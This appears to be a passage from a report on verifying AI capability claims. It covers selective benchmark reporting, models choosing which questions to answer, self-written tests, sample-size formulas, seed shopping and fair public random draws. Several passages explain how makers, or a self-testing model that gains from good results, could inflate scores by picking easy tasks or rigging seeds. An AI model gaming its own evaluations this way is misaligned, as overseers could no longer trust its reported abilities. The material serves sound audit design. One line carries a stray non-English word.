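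To test for gaming, the researchers split 19 benchmarks created in 2024 or later into two groups: nine on which at least one of eight large AI developers had published a result, and ten on which none had. They then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. The two estimates are comparable only if the groups share a benchmark, so the researchers added a linking benchmark to both, repeated the analysis with different linking benchmarks, and averaged the results.

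Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicised benchmarks, equal to between two and three months of progress at the usual rate. The researchers split the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each link, to see how often chance would produce a gap that large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so on average a random split produced a gap at least as large about a fifth of the time.

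This is decent evidence that makers are not generally inflating their publicised scores by a large amount. But nineteen benchmarks are too few to detect a modest effect reliably, and an average over many models can hide one maker that inflates its scores heavily. A benchmark counted as publicised even if only one developer had reported it once. The researchers also left out systems built around one benchmark, such as the many specialised set-ups for the coding test SWE-bench Verified. That makes sense for measuring general capability, but it removes some of the systems most likely to have inflated scores. Epoch AI, the research group behind the paper, ran some of the tests itself with consistent settings, so those results would not reveal a maker's flattering choice of settings. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the work and employs two of its authors.

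The method is also much better at detecting uneven gaming than gaming that every maker does to the same degree. It estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, so if every maker tuned its models equally well to a benchmark, the benchmark would mostly just appear easy. The result doesn't contradict the findings about Chatbot Arena, which was not among the benchmarks.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported themselves, covering 354 model configurations and 148 benchmarks. Although these scores cover only 10.3% of the possible combinations, they predicted how models ranked on benchmarks that the researchers had held back better than a curated set of ten benchmarks did. In the stricter of two comparisons, the rank correlation (which is 1 when two rankings match exactly) was 0.804 for the curated set and 0.839 for the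 wider collection.

They also tested the effect of adding near-identical benchmarks, as might happen if makers reported several similar coding tests. Adding copies of existing benchmarks moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking when every benchmark counted equally, and by 0.63 places when similar benchmarks shared their weight.

Weighting can stop a repeated result from counting several times, but it can't recover an unpublished result. The held-back scores also came from developers, so a bias shared by all the published scores would not make the predictions less accurate. An empty cell could mean that the developer never ran the test, or that it ran the test and disliked the result.

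### When silence is bad news

Economists have worked out when a reader should treat such a gap as bad news. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a seller who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them. A buyer who understands this should assume the worst about whatever the seller leaves out.

Suppose everybody knows that a maker has run a benchmark, and that its score is equally likely to be 60, 70, 80 or 90. If makers never published, readers would assume the average, 75, so a maker with 80 or 90 would publish. Silence would then mean 60 or 70, which averages 65, so a maker with 70 would publish too. Now silence can only mean 60. Nobody can gain by hiding a score, and readers can work out every score without a disclosure rule.

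The argument fails if the maker may not have run the test. Suppose readers think there is a 50% chance that it didn't. Makers with an 80 or 90 still publish, but the silent makers now include both those that never ran the test, whose models would average 75, and those hiding a 60 or 70. Together, the silent makers' models would average about 72, so a maker with a 60 or 70 is better off saying nothing.

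Readers can reasonably be suspicious when a maker leaves out a benchmark that it reported for its previous model and that all its rivals report. The omission is much less suspicious if the benchmark is obscure or expensive to run. Most of the empty cells in Lin and Lin's collection are probably tests the maker never ran, because few makers would run 148 benchmarks on every model.

A reader can even learn more from a selected result than from a random one, if they know how many results it was selected from. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, showed that whether selection helps depends on how the noise is distributed. It helps when the noise is normally distributed. The best of ten equal variants then scores 1.54 standard deviations too high on average, but a reader who knows there were ten can subtract this. The remaining error has a standard deviation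 of 0.59, compared with 1 for a single random score, so the corrected score is about as informative as the average of three random scores. If the noise occasionally produces extremely high scores, selection can make the score less informative, because the best one is likely to be a fluke.

An example with pass-or-fail tasks shows how much the tasks' difficulty matters. Suppose a model is equally likely to be good or poor, and a reader has to guess which. On easy tasks, the good model succeeds 90% of the time and the poor one 60%. On hard tasks, the rates are 10% and 1%. The reader learns either the result of one random task or the best result from ten.

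| Tasks | Wrong guesses after one random result | Wrong guesses after the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (90% against 60%) | 35% | 50% |
| Hard (10% against 1%) | 46% | 22% |

On the easy tasks, both models almost always succeed at least once, so a reader who sees only the selected result can do little better than chance at telling them apart. On the hard tasks, the good model usually succeeds at least once in ten attempts, and the poor one usually doesn't.

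Readers can allow for selective reporting only if they know what the maker could have reported. Visitors to Chatbot Arena in March 2025 didn't know about Meta's 27 variants, so they couldn't wonder about the missing scores or correct the published one. For identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the right correction is about 13 points if there were 27 and zero if there was only one. Secrecy also hurts a maker that tested only one model, because it can't prove this and sceptical readers will mark its score down too. Claims about AI in mathematics have a similar problem, because makers often announce proofs without saying how many problems their AI attempted.

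Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of variants the maker drops, and set a public limit on private variants, such as three. The limit alone would help readers, because if a maker can test no more than three variants for a launch, luck can add at most about 0.85 standard deviations on average.

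## What happens when a model picks its own tests?

A model can help choose its own tests by deciding which of someone else's questions to answer, predicting which ones it could solve before trying any, or writing the questions. Skipping questions doesn't change how many the verifier set, but a model that writes its own test decides what the test covers, how hard it is and sometimes what counts as a right answer.

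### Answering 40 questions out of 100

Suppose a verifier sets 100 questions and a model answers 40 of them, getting 38 right. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 40%. It is 95% accurate on the questions it chose and 38% accurate overall. The model's maker could truthfully advertise the 95%, and a reader who saw only that figure couldn't tell this model from one that answered all 100 questions and got 95 right.

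Declining to answer is often sensible. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, which worked out when a system should refuse to classify something, based on how bad an error would be compared with a refusal. A model that answers only when it is very sure will usually have low coverage, meaning it answers a small share of the questions, and high accuracy on those it answers. If it becomes less cautious, its coverage rises and its accuracy tends to fall. Comparing two models' accuracy on the questions they chose to answer is therefore fair only if their coverage is about the same.

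The 38% may also understate how many questions the model can answer correctly, because it might have got some of the 60 questions it skipped right. Its score on all 100 questions could have been anywhere from 38% to 98%. The verifier can find out by making the model answer the questions it skipped. If it gets 12 of them right, then it was right to answer 38 questions and to skip 48, so 86% of its decisions were good. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) calls this figure abstain accuracy. It measures how well the model separates the questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, which neither the 95% nor the 38% does.

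### How often do leading models guess?

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that scores knowledge and restraint together. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) had 6,000 short factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no search tools. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident and to treat saying nothing as better than being wrong. A second model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

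The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, which includes partially correct answers and questions it skipped. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. The model in the example above would get these results if it skipped 60 questions or if it answered all of them:

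| | Skips 60 questions | Answers all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, skipped | 38, 2, 60 | 50, 50, 0 |
| Accuracy on questions answered | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy overall | 38% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 3% | 100% |
| Net score | 36 | 0 |

Ordinary accuracy rewards guessing, since a guess might be right and a wrong one loses no points. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so guessing raises the score on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

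In November 2026 the hallucination rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's models guessed much less, with rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon on the results page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

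A rate of 59% means that Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to get fully right, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong. Some of those wrong answers may not have been guesses in the ordinary sense, because a model can be confidently mistaken. Lucky guesses, meanwhile, count as knowledge. The questions are also harder than those most people ask, because the benchmark's designers tried them on leading models and used the results to keep the set difficult.

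The most accurate model on that page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22%, or roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. The same arithmetic for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a net score of 54, gives about 59% right and just under 5% wrong. Leaving aside partially correct answers, Fable answered about 90% of the questions and was right on about 76% of those, while Carbon answered about 63% and was right on about 93%. Fable got more questions right, but a user who acted on every answer would have been misled more often by Fable than by Carbon.

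A model's tendency to guess can also change far more than its knowledge. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had dropped from 92% to 51%, while accuracy had risen only modestly.

Rewarding restraint creates a loophole, because a model that never answers is never wrong. The hallucination rate is therefore much more informative alongside accuracy than alone. On the original benchmark, a model that never answered would have had a net score of zero, which, as Jackson and colleagues point out, would have put it fourth out of 36 models. No model came close to this, and the most cautious one still attempted 42% of the questions. The firm's overall index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately and gives accuracy twice as much weight, so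 a model that never answered would still get a third of the available credit.

Even so, a model can distort the results only to a limited extent by choosing which questions to answer. Artificial Analysis sets the questions, 3,000 in the current version, and counts skipped ones in the total. Anyone can therefore work out what share of the whole set the model got right.

### When students choose their exam questions

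Exams that let students choose, say, three of five essay questions raise a harder problem, because students end up taking different tests. Howard Wainer and David Thissen reviewed the practice in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing* (1994), drawing on the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school students take for university credit. They doubted that choice makes an exam fairer.

Suppose students must answer either question A or question B. Those who choose A average 70 marks and those who choose B average 60. The first group may be better students, or A may be the easier question. To find out, an examiner would need to know how the students who chose B would have done on A. If they would have averaged 75, they are the stronger group and picked the harder question, whereas an average of 50 would make them the weaker group. The exam contains no evidence either way, because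 they never answered A.

Examiners routinely adjust for differences in difficulty between exam papers that are assigned at random. The adjustment is unreliable when students choose their own questions, because they skip some partly out of an expectation that they'll do badly. Compulsory questions help to compare students' general ability, but they don't show how a student who skipped a question on the French Revolution would have answered it.

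To see how well students choose exam questions, researchers have asked them which of two questions they would pick and then made them answer both. Wang, Wainer and Thissen did this with chemistry questions in 1995, and Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang with history essays in 1997. Students did not always choose well. In the history study, most did at least as well on the topic they preferred, but a sizeable minority wrote a better essay on the other one. A mark on a chosen question therefore depends on knowledge of the subject, the difficulty of the question and skill at choosing, and the mark alone isn't enough to separate them.

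Accuracy on the questions a model chose to answer has the same flaw. But a tester can easily repeat the students' experiment with an AI, because a model can choose its questions in one session and answer every question in another.

### Predicting success before trying

Yang and colleagues ran that experiment with 490 mathematics problems: 300 grade-school word problems, 100 from a set of competition-style problems and 90 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. Before attempting a problem, each model had to choose whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. The researchers separately had each model attempt all 490 problems once, including those it had chosen to delegate.

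The study tested six families of models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 and several whose weights are public. Every model chose to attempt more problems than it got right, and some chose to attempt nearly every problem.

Some of this gap is probably overconfidence, but the gap alone doesn't prove it. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Its best prediction for each problem is success, so it should choose to solve all 100, even though it will get only about 70 right. The choice also depends on what "can solve" means. In their later experiments, the researchers counted an open-ended mathematics problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. A model with a 20% chance per attempt would meet that standard about two-thirds of the time.

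A model can delegate the right number of problems and still pick the wrong ones, so matching rates would not prove good judgement. Qwen3-4B, a small model, learned from worked explanations of which problems it could solve. It then chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and could in fact solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right. Choosing to solve every problem would have been better, with 81.8% of decisions right.

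Another training method, reinforcement learning, worked better. The model received a reward of plus one if its choice matched its earlier record on that problem and minus one if it didn't. After training, 87.8% of Qwen3-4B's decisions were right, and the model kept its ability to solve problems. On a new set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, it chose to solve 90.7% of the easiest group and 5.8% of the hardest.

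A model could do this just by learning which problems most models find hard. To test that, the researchers took two trained models' choices on 722 programming problems and compared them with how often each model, and an unrelated one, solved those problems. Each model's choices matched its own record more closely than the other model's. That is good evidence that training taught the models something about their own abilities, though the correlations were fairly weak, between 0.22 and 0.32 after controlling for the other model's results.

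### Questions about the model's own behaviour

Predicting success is one kind of self-knowledge. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested nine kinds. For example, they asked a model to predict whether a change to the prompt would change its answer, which of three changes was most likely to do so, and how often some feature would appear in its output. They then ran the model several times and compared what it did with its prediction.

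The study also accounts for predictions that are right for uninteresting reasons. If a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. The study therefore reports skill, meaning the improvement over a simple rule based only on the model's overall tendencies.

Current models had some skill at predicting their own behavior, but well short of the maximum. Several leading models were less skilled than smaller ones at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school arithmetic problem and predicted that adding a short misleading statement would not change their answer. When researchers added it, GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini in all ten. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for a certain task would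 use at least one of a list of common built-in functions, but only one of five samples did.

Reinforcement learning improved the average skill of three families of open models, and some of the improvement carried over to kinds of question they had not trained on. But when the researchers tested how training transferred between models, they found no consistent sign that a model was examining its own workings. This doesn't conflict with the programming result above, because training labels based on a model's past successes can teach it where it tends to fail without giving it any special access to how it reaches an answer.

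Self-predictions are therefore a poor substitute for tests. They can still save time, such as by suggesting which problems to send to a stronger system, and a verifier can measure how far to trust them. But in every experiment described here, the researchers had to run the model on the cases, including the ones it would have avoided.

### A model that writes the exam

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) left much more of the work to a model. A "scientist" model invents tasks for a "subject" model, and the two can be the same model.

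The process starts from an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. At each step:

1. The scientist sees a random selection from the archive and proposes a new family of tasks as computer code, with specific examples, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers.
2. It reviews its proposal for errors, checks how easily the subject solves the tasks and adjusts the difficulty.
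3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. If it succeeds consistently, the archive records a capability, and if it fails consistently, a failure.

Code does the scoring where there is one correct answer. For open-ended tasks, such as creative writing, OpenAI's model GPT-4o acts as the judge.

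In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. In 5,000 rounds it produced 1,330 tasks that passed the filter, at roughly 10 cents each. They ranged from legal interpretation to code and logic puzzles. GPT-4o solved a new 17-clue variant of a well-known riddle but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. When told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two but didn't replace "dog". Human testers might never have tried these combinations.

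People recruited online then checked the work and judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers mostly agreed with the automatic scores, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic scoring was slightly too lenient, more often passing answers that people failed than failing answers that people passed. Agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult, though the human raters may sometimes have been wrong on those.

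Most of the findings are probably sound, but any single one needs checking. In one of the paper's own examples, GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views. Read literally, the front view is seven units high, with a три-unit triangle on top of a four-unit square, but the side view is only five units high. GPT-4o described a square pyramid that was three units high from base to tip and five units high in total. The paper presents this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

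### When the examiner and the candidate are the same model

Using one model as both scientist and subject is cheap and lets the scientist tailor the difficulty to the subject, but both roles then have the same blind spots. If the model lacks knowledge of a branch of chemistry, it is unlikely to write good questions about that branch, so the tests are likely to miss the gap.

Errors in marking can be worse. Suppose a model misunderstands 20 of 100 questions in the same way every time. If it writes the answer key, the key will be wrong on those 20 questions and the model's answers will match it. The model will score 100%, though its true accuracy is 80%. A different model that answered every question correctly would score 80% on the same key.

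Filtering can raise the score further. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 78 capabilities, such as linear equations, and write tasks for each. The same model solved the tasks to produce the answer key, then checked its solutions and removed tasks it had solved wrongly or not at all. This left 8,529 tasks. The researchers inspected a selection by hand and found strong agreement with the automatic checks, so the answers are probably mostly right. But the procedure tends to remove the problems that o4-mini can't do. A test like this could compare weaker models reasonably well, but it would overstate o4-mini's ability and couldn't show how much better a stronger model was on the removed problems.

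All of this can happen without any attempt to cheat. If the model or its maker also gains from a good result, the scientist could favour easy tasks, and the subject's passes would then be as selectively chosen as the best scores a company picks to report. Using a scientist from another developer would reduce that risk. It would also probably make fewer of the same mistakes as the subject, though models trained on similar text may still share many of them.

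### Why 1,330 tasks do not give a success rate

The share of GPT-4o's 1,330 tasks that it solved can't be treated as its success rate, because nobody specified a domain that those tasks represent. The novelty filter keeps only one example of a common kind of request, but it keeps every rare puzzle that looks new. About 20% of proposals were still passing the filter after 5,000 rounds, so the list was far from complete, and a longer run would have given a different mix.

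Adjusting the difficulty causes a more basic problem. If a scientist makes tasks harder until the subject succeeds about half the time, a strong model and a weak one would both score about 50%, on very different tasks. This method is useful for finding the limit of a model's ability, but it can't measure how often the model succeeds in ordinary use. Giving both models the same tasks would at least allow a comparison. Lu and colleagues did run a weaker model, Llama3-8B, on GPT-4o's list, but the result still covers only tasks that GPT-4o invented and adjusted for itself.

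Tests that a model writes for itself are best suited to showing that there is at least one task of a given kind that it can do, or one that it fails. The model's own description isn't enough to establish whether a task was hard. An unexpected failure is often more useful than a success because the verifier can write new questions to investigate it. To measure self-knowledge, the verifier should set the questions, record which ones the model chooses to answer, and then make it answer all of them. Measuring a rate across a domain also requires someone other than the model to define the domain.

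## How many randomly drawn tests does a claim need, and who draws them?

Once someone other than the model has defined the domain, the verifier can draw test cases from it at random. In the earlier example, the claim was that the model could do 90% of 1,000 tasks. A model that met the claim passed about 18 of 20 random tests, and a model that could do only 60% of the tasks passed about 12, so the verifier needs a pass mark between 12 and 18.

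If a model succeeds on a share p of the tasks, its chance of passing at least m of k random tests is

P(pass) = Σ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from m to k,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j tests the model passes. The formula assumes independent draws, which is very nearly right for 20 tasks out of 1,000.

| Pass mark out of 20 | A 90% model passes (completeness) | A 60% model passes (soundness error) |
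|---|---|---|
| 14 | 99.8% | 25.0% |
| 15 | 98.9% | 12.6% |
| 16 | 95.7% | 5.1% |
| 17 | 86.7% | 1.6% |
| 18 | 67.7% | 0.4% |

A pass mark of 16 is a reasonable compromise. If it is raised to 18, the weak model almost never passes, but the check rejects an honest maker almost a third of the time. With a fixed number of tests, the verifier can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

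The last column applies only to a model that passes 60% of tests on average. The claim is also false for a model that averages 80%, but that model passes 16 or more tests about 63% of the time. With 100 tests from a large domain and a pass mark of 86, a model that averages 90% reaches the pass mark about 93% of the time, and one that averages 80% reaches it about 8% of the time.

The number of tests also depends on how much the maker claims. *KinyaMed* (2026) calculates this for a medical system that has to recognise critical cases, and requires strong evidence that the system catches more than 91% of them. If its true rate is 97%, it needs 145 critical cases to have at least an 80% chance of passing. At 95% it needs 365, and at 93% it needs 1,535. A maker can therefore avoid a lot of testing by claiming a little less than it believes the system can do.

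### Twenty passes out of twenty

A universal claim needs a pass mark of 100%, since one failure refutes it. A model that fails on a fraction e of cases passes all k random tests with probability (1 − e)ᵏ. If it fails one case in 100, it passes all 20 tests 82% of the time, all 100 tests 37% and all 300 tests 5%.

The same formula gives a likely upper limit on the error rate of a model with a perfect record. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 5% and solving for e gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors use this "rule of three" for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it for more than 30 patients and warn surgeons to remember it when they read reports of zero complications.

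After 300 passes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. After 20 passes, the bound is 14%, so a perfect score on 20 tests is decent evidence for a claimed success rate of 80% but weak evidence for one of 99%.

### Measuring a rate

A verifier may want to estimate an AI's success rate, p, rather than accept or reject a claim about it. The score on n random tests has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of scores fall within two standard deviations of p. To get within g of p that often, the verifier needs about 4p(1 − p)/g² tests. When p is 50%, this is 1/g², or about 100 tests for a margin of ten percentage points, 400 for five and 10,000 for one. When p is 90%, the verifier needs about a third as many.

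Couteau and colleagues prove that, for rates not close to 0 or 100%, a verifier sampling from a real population needs on the order of 1/g² fresh cases, however long it interacts with the prover. The prover can still do most of the work of evaluating those cases.

The usual margin of error is unreliable for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it shrinks to zero when a model gets everything right, even on a test of only 20 questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian calculation or the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples. For 20 passes out of 20, both methods give a lower end of about 84%. For 16 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 58% to 92%. A model that only just passes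 the check in the example could therefore plausibly have a true pass rate of 60% or 90%, so the maker shouldn't advertise the pass as a measurement of 90%.

All these formulas count independent tests. Running the same 20 tasks 50 times each gives 1,000 results from only 20 tasks. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a finding from repeated tests of coding ability that an interval treating every run as a separate test is about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. Near-copies create a similar problem. The cases in *KinyaMed* come from a small stock of seed phrases, so the number of independent tests is closer to the number of phrases than to the number of cases.

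### Can ten well-chosen questions replace a benchmark?

Because testing is expensive, researchers have looked for small sets of questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark. They use earlier models' results to find questions that represent many others, and some have proposed using as few as ten. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) compared four such methods with random draws, using the results of several hundred models.

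One study measured how far apart two models had to be on the full benchmark before a small set of questions would rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. On MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, ten random questions needed a gap of 20 percentage points, while the best selection method needed about three. On the harder MMLU-Pro, no method could reliably rank models less than 3.5 points apart with ten questions. This is a serious limitation because people often want to compare models with close scores. Among 32 models of similar size, 25 questions were too few to reliably rank about half of the pairs.

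At around 250 questions, random draws became competitive with the selection methods on the larger benchmarks, and all the methods could rank models two points apart. Ranking two models this close is easier than measuring either one's accuracy to within two points, because both answer the same questions, so much of the luck in which questions were drawn cancels out.

Clever selection is useful to a developer who wants a quick, rough comparison of its own models. It seems less suitable for checking a maker that the verifier doesn't trust, because the study did not involve makers trying to cheat, and a maker that knew the ten chosen questions could prepare for them. A fresh random draw of 250 questions loses little precision and is much harder to prepare for.

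### When random tests support a universal claim

Random tests ordinarily can't establish that a program is right on every input. Rubinfeld and Chronis (2006), in *Randomness and Computation*, give the example of a program that should return whatever number it receives, and does, except that it returns 2 when given 3. A tester will miss the mistake unless one of the tests is 3.

For some functions, however, a user can recover the right answer even on an input where the program is wrong. Here the user could ask for the values at 4 and 1 and subtract, which gives 3. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, developed this idea into a general method called self-correction. Its simplest form requires a function where f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r.

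Take the function that multiplies a number by 7 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The inputs run from 0 to 100, and sums that go past 100 wrap round to 0. To find f(20) using a program that is sometimes wrong:

1. Pick r at random from the 101 inputs, say 55.
2. Ask the program for f(75) and f(55). If it is right on both, it answers 20 and 82.
3. Subtract to get −62, which wraps round to 39. This is correct, since 7 × 20 is 140, and 140 − 101 is 39.

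Since r is equally likely to be any input, so is x + r. Each of the two questions is therefore a random test on its own, even though the user chose x. If the program is wrong on a share d of inputs, each answer has a chance d of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2d. This holds for every x, including those on which the program always fails. Repeating the procedure with fresh values of r and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. If d is 5%, the most common of 15 results is wrong at most about once in 30,000 times.

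Random tests can therefore support the claim that, on any input, the program and the corrector together give the right answer with very high probability. The program alone may still be wrong on the input that someone cares about. The argument also assumes that the program is fixed, because a prover that could change its answers after seeing both questions could make the subtraction give any result.

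The user still has to find out whether d is small. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains how to do this without knowing any correct answers in advance. One test checks whether the program's answers for two random inputs add up to its answer for their sum. A second checks that increasing an input by one changes the answer by the right amount, which catches a program that always answers zero. A fairly high pass rate on the first test isn't enough to show that d is small. Rubinfeld and Chronis describe a function, found by Coppersmith, that passes this test for seven-ninths of all pairs, though the closest linear function agrees with it on only a third of inputs.

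Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, credit Richard Lipton with the version for polynomials. The user draws a random line through x, asks for the function's value at other points on the line, fits a polynomial to the answers and uses it to find the value at x. A polynomial of degree D needs D + 1 points, so if a fraction d of all possible answers are wrong, the chance of getting the wrong value at x is at most (D + 1)d. Lipton noted that the method works for the permanent, which is computed from a square grid of numbers and is extremely hard to calculate for large grids.

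Most tasks people give AI models have no such structure. For example, nobody knows how to combine a question about a patient's symptoms with a random question so that each question the model sees looks random, and then recover the original answer from the replies. Multiplication is an exception, so a user could correct a language model's multiplication this way if the model were right often enough on random numbers.

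When a function has this structure, its hardest inputs are not much harder than its average ones, because anyone who can solve random inputs can use those solutions to solve any input. Medicine and law don't seem to have this structure, since a rare drug interaction can be far harder than a typical exam question. Feigenbaum and Fortnow also show that NP-complete problems, which include many scheduling and packing problems, can't have it if the user must choose all the random questions in advance. Their result depends on a standard assumption in complexity theory, that the "polynomial hierarchy" of increasingly hard classes of problems doesn't collapse.

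### Shopping for a lucky seed

Software usually draws random tests with a generator that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same tests. If the AI's maker draws the tests and publishes the seed, anyone can repeat the draw, but they can't tell how many other seeds the maker tried first.

In the example, each seed gives the 60% model about a 5.1% chance of passing at least 16 of 20 tests. If its maker can try 50 seeds, the chance that at least one gives a passing exam is 1 − (1 − 0.051)⁵⁰, or about 93%. The search takes almost no extra computing, because once the maker has run the model on all 1,000 tasks, it can look up the result for any seed without running the model again. Finding a seed on which the model passes all 20 tests would take about 30,000 attempts on average, which a laptop could do very quickly.

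Researchers can also inflate a score by training a model with many random seeds and reporting only the best result. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this effect across 1,965 datasets. Reporting the best of 100 seeds raised the score by 0.026, on a scale that ends at 1, for one common method and made no difference for another, whose training involves no chance.

If the verifier chooses the seed, the verifier could rig the exam instead. A verifier that wanted the model to fail, and already knew its results on the list, could also try 50 seeds. It would have about an 89% chance of finding an exam that a model with 90% true accuracy fails.

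### Fix everything, then draw

The remedy is to take the seed from a public source that neither side controls, and to settle everything else before the value exists. The order matters:

1. The maker fixes the model. It can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files, which would change if anyone altered them, without publishing the files.
2. The maker fixes the claim, including the number of tests, the pass mark and the scoring rule.
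3. Both sides fix the list of tasks, or the program that generates them, and the exact rule for turning a seed into a set of tasks.
4. They name a future public value, such as the winning numbers of a particular lottery on a particular date.
5. After the lottery, anyone can work out the tasks. The maker runs the model on them and publishes the result, whatever it is.

If the value were known before step 1, the maker could train the model on the 20 tasks. If it were known before step 3, the maker could reorder the list until the seed selected easy ones. Step 4 has to specify a single draw, because otherwise the maker could look at 50 lotteries afterwards and choose one whose seed selected easy tasks. The commitments also have to be public, or the maker could prepare 50 audits privately and reveal only one that passed.

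Couteau and colleagues suggest a lottery, partly because anyone able to steer the winning numbers could profit from them more directly than by passing an AI audit. Another option is a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random value at regular intervals. The League of Entropy, a group of organisations that jointly generate such values, runs one. A hash of the prover's own messages can also supply the seed, though the prover may then be able to try many versions of those messages.

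A public draw also lets the maker run the model on the drawn cases just once, because any number of auditors can reconstruct the same cases and check the maker's claims. But the result applies only to the model, generator and scoring rule that the parties fixed, so an updated model needs a new audit with a new draw.

### Tossing a coin with someone you don't trust

If no suitable public source exists, the two sides can make a random number together. In 1981, Manuel Blum described a way for two people to toss a coin by telephone, and the same idea works for seeds. Suppose the maker and the verifier want a number from 0 to 999. Each secretly picks one and publishes a commitment, which hides the number from everyone else and prevents the sender from changing it. A commitment can be a hash of the number together with a long random string. Without that string, the other side could hash all 1,000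 possibilities and see which one matched.

Once both commitments are public, both sides open them. If the maker picked 417 and the verifier picked 805, the sum is 1,222, and dropping the thousands leaves 222. If the verifier picked its number at random, every result is equally likely whatever the maker picked, because the maker had to commit before seeing the verifier's number. This works with any number of contributors as long as one is honest, even if all the others collude.

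The weakness is that whoever opens last already knows what the result will be and, if they don't like it, can refuse to open and blame a technical fault. If the rules then require a fresh start, the maker of the 60% model gets a second draw, and its chance of passing rises from about 5% to 10%. If the rules instead leave out the missing number, the problem can be worse with several contributors. Six colluding contributors who open last can each reveal or withhold a number, which gives them 64 possible totals to choose from and about a 96% chance that at least one lets the 60% model pass.

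The rules can count the maker's quitting as a failed audit, but they also need to deal with a verifier that quits because the model is about to pass. Each side could put down a deposit that it loses by quitting, although a big enough commercial prize might be worth the loss. In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that no protocol can remove this kind of bias completely when half or more of the participants may cheat. Beacons like the League of Entropy's reduce the problem by letting any sufficiently large subset of the members compute the value, so a few can't block it by leaving. However, a subset of that size could also secretly compute values early.

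### What a fair draw can't fix

Even a fair draw samples only from the domain that somebody chose. If a program generates the cases, the result applies to generated cases, and real users may ask different questions. Couteau and colleagues calculate how far off the result can be. If the probability of any kind of case differs by at most two percentage points between the generated questions and the real ones, the overall success rate can be off by at most two points. But for a group that makes up 10% of the generated cases, the calculation guarantees only that the group's success rate is within 50 points of the true one. Their protocols can't measure how close the two sets of questions are, so somebody has to establish that separately.

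Random tests are also poor at finding rare failures. A developer might claim that a model never calls a dangerous mixture of household cleaners safe. If the model answers 1,000 random questions without a mistake, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. At a million such questions a day, that would still allow 3,000 dangerous answers. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Someone looking for the one mixture in 10,000 that the model gets wrong would probably do better by using chemistry to choose questions than by drawing them at random.

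## What can go wrong when the verifier picks the tests?

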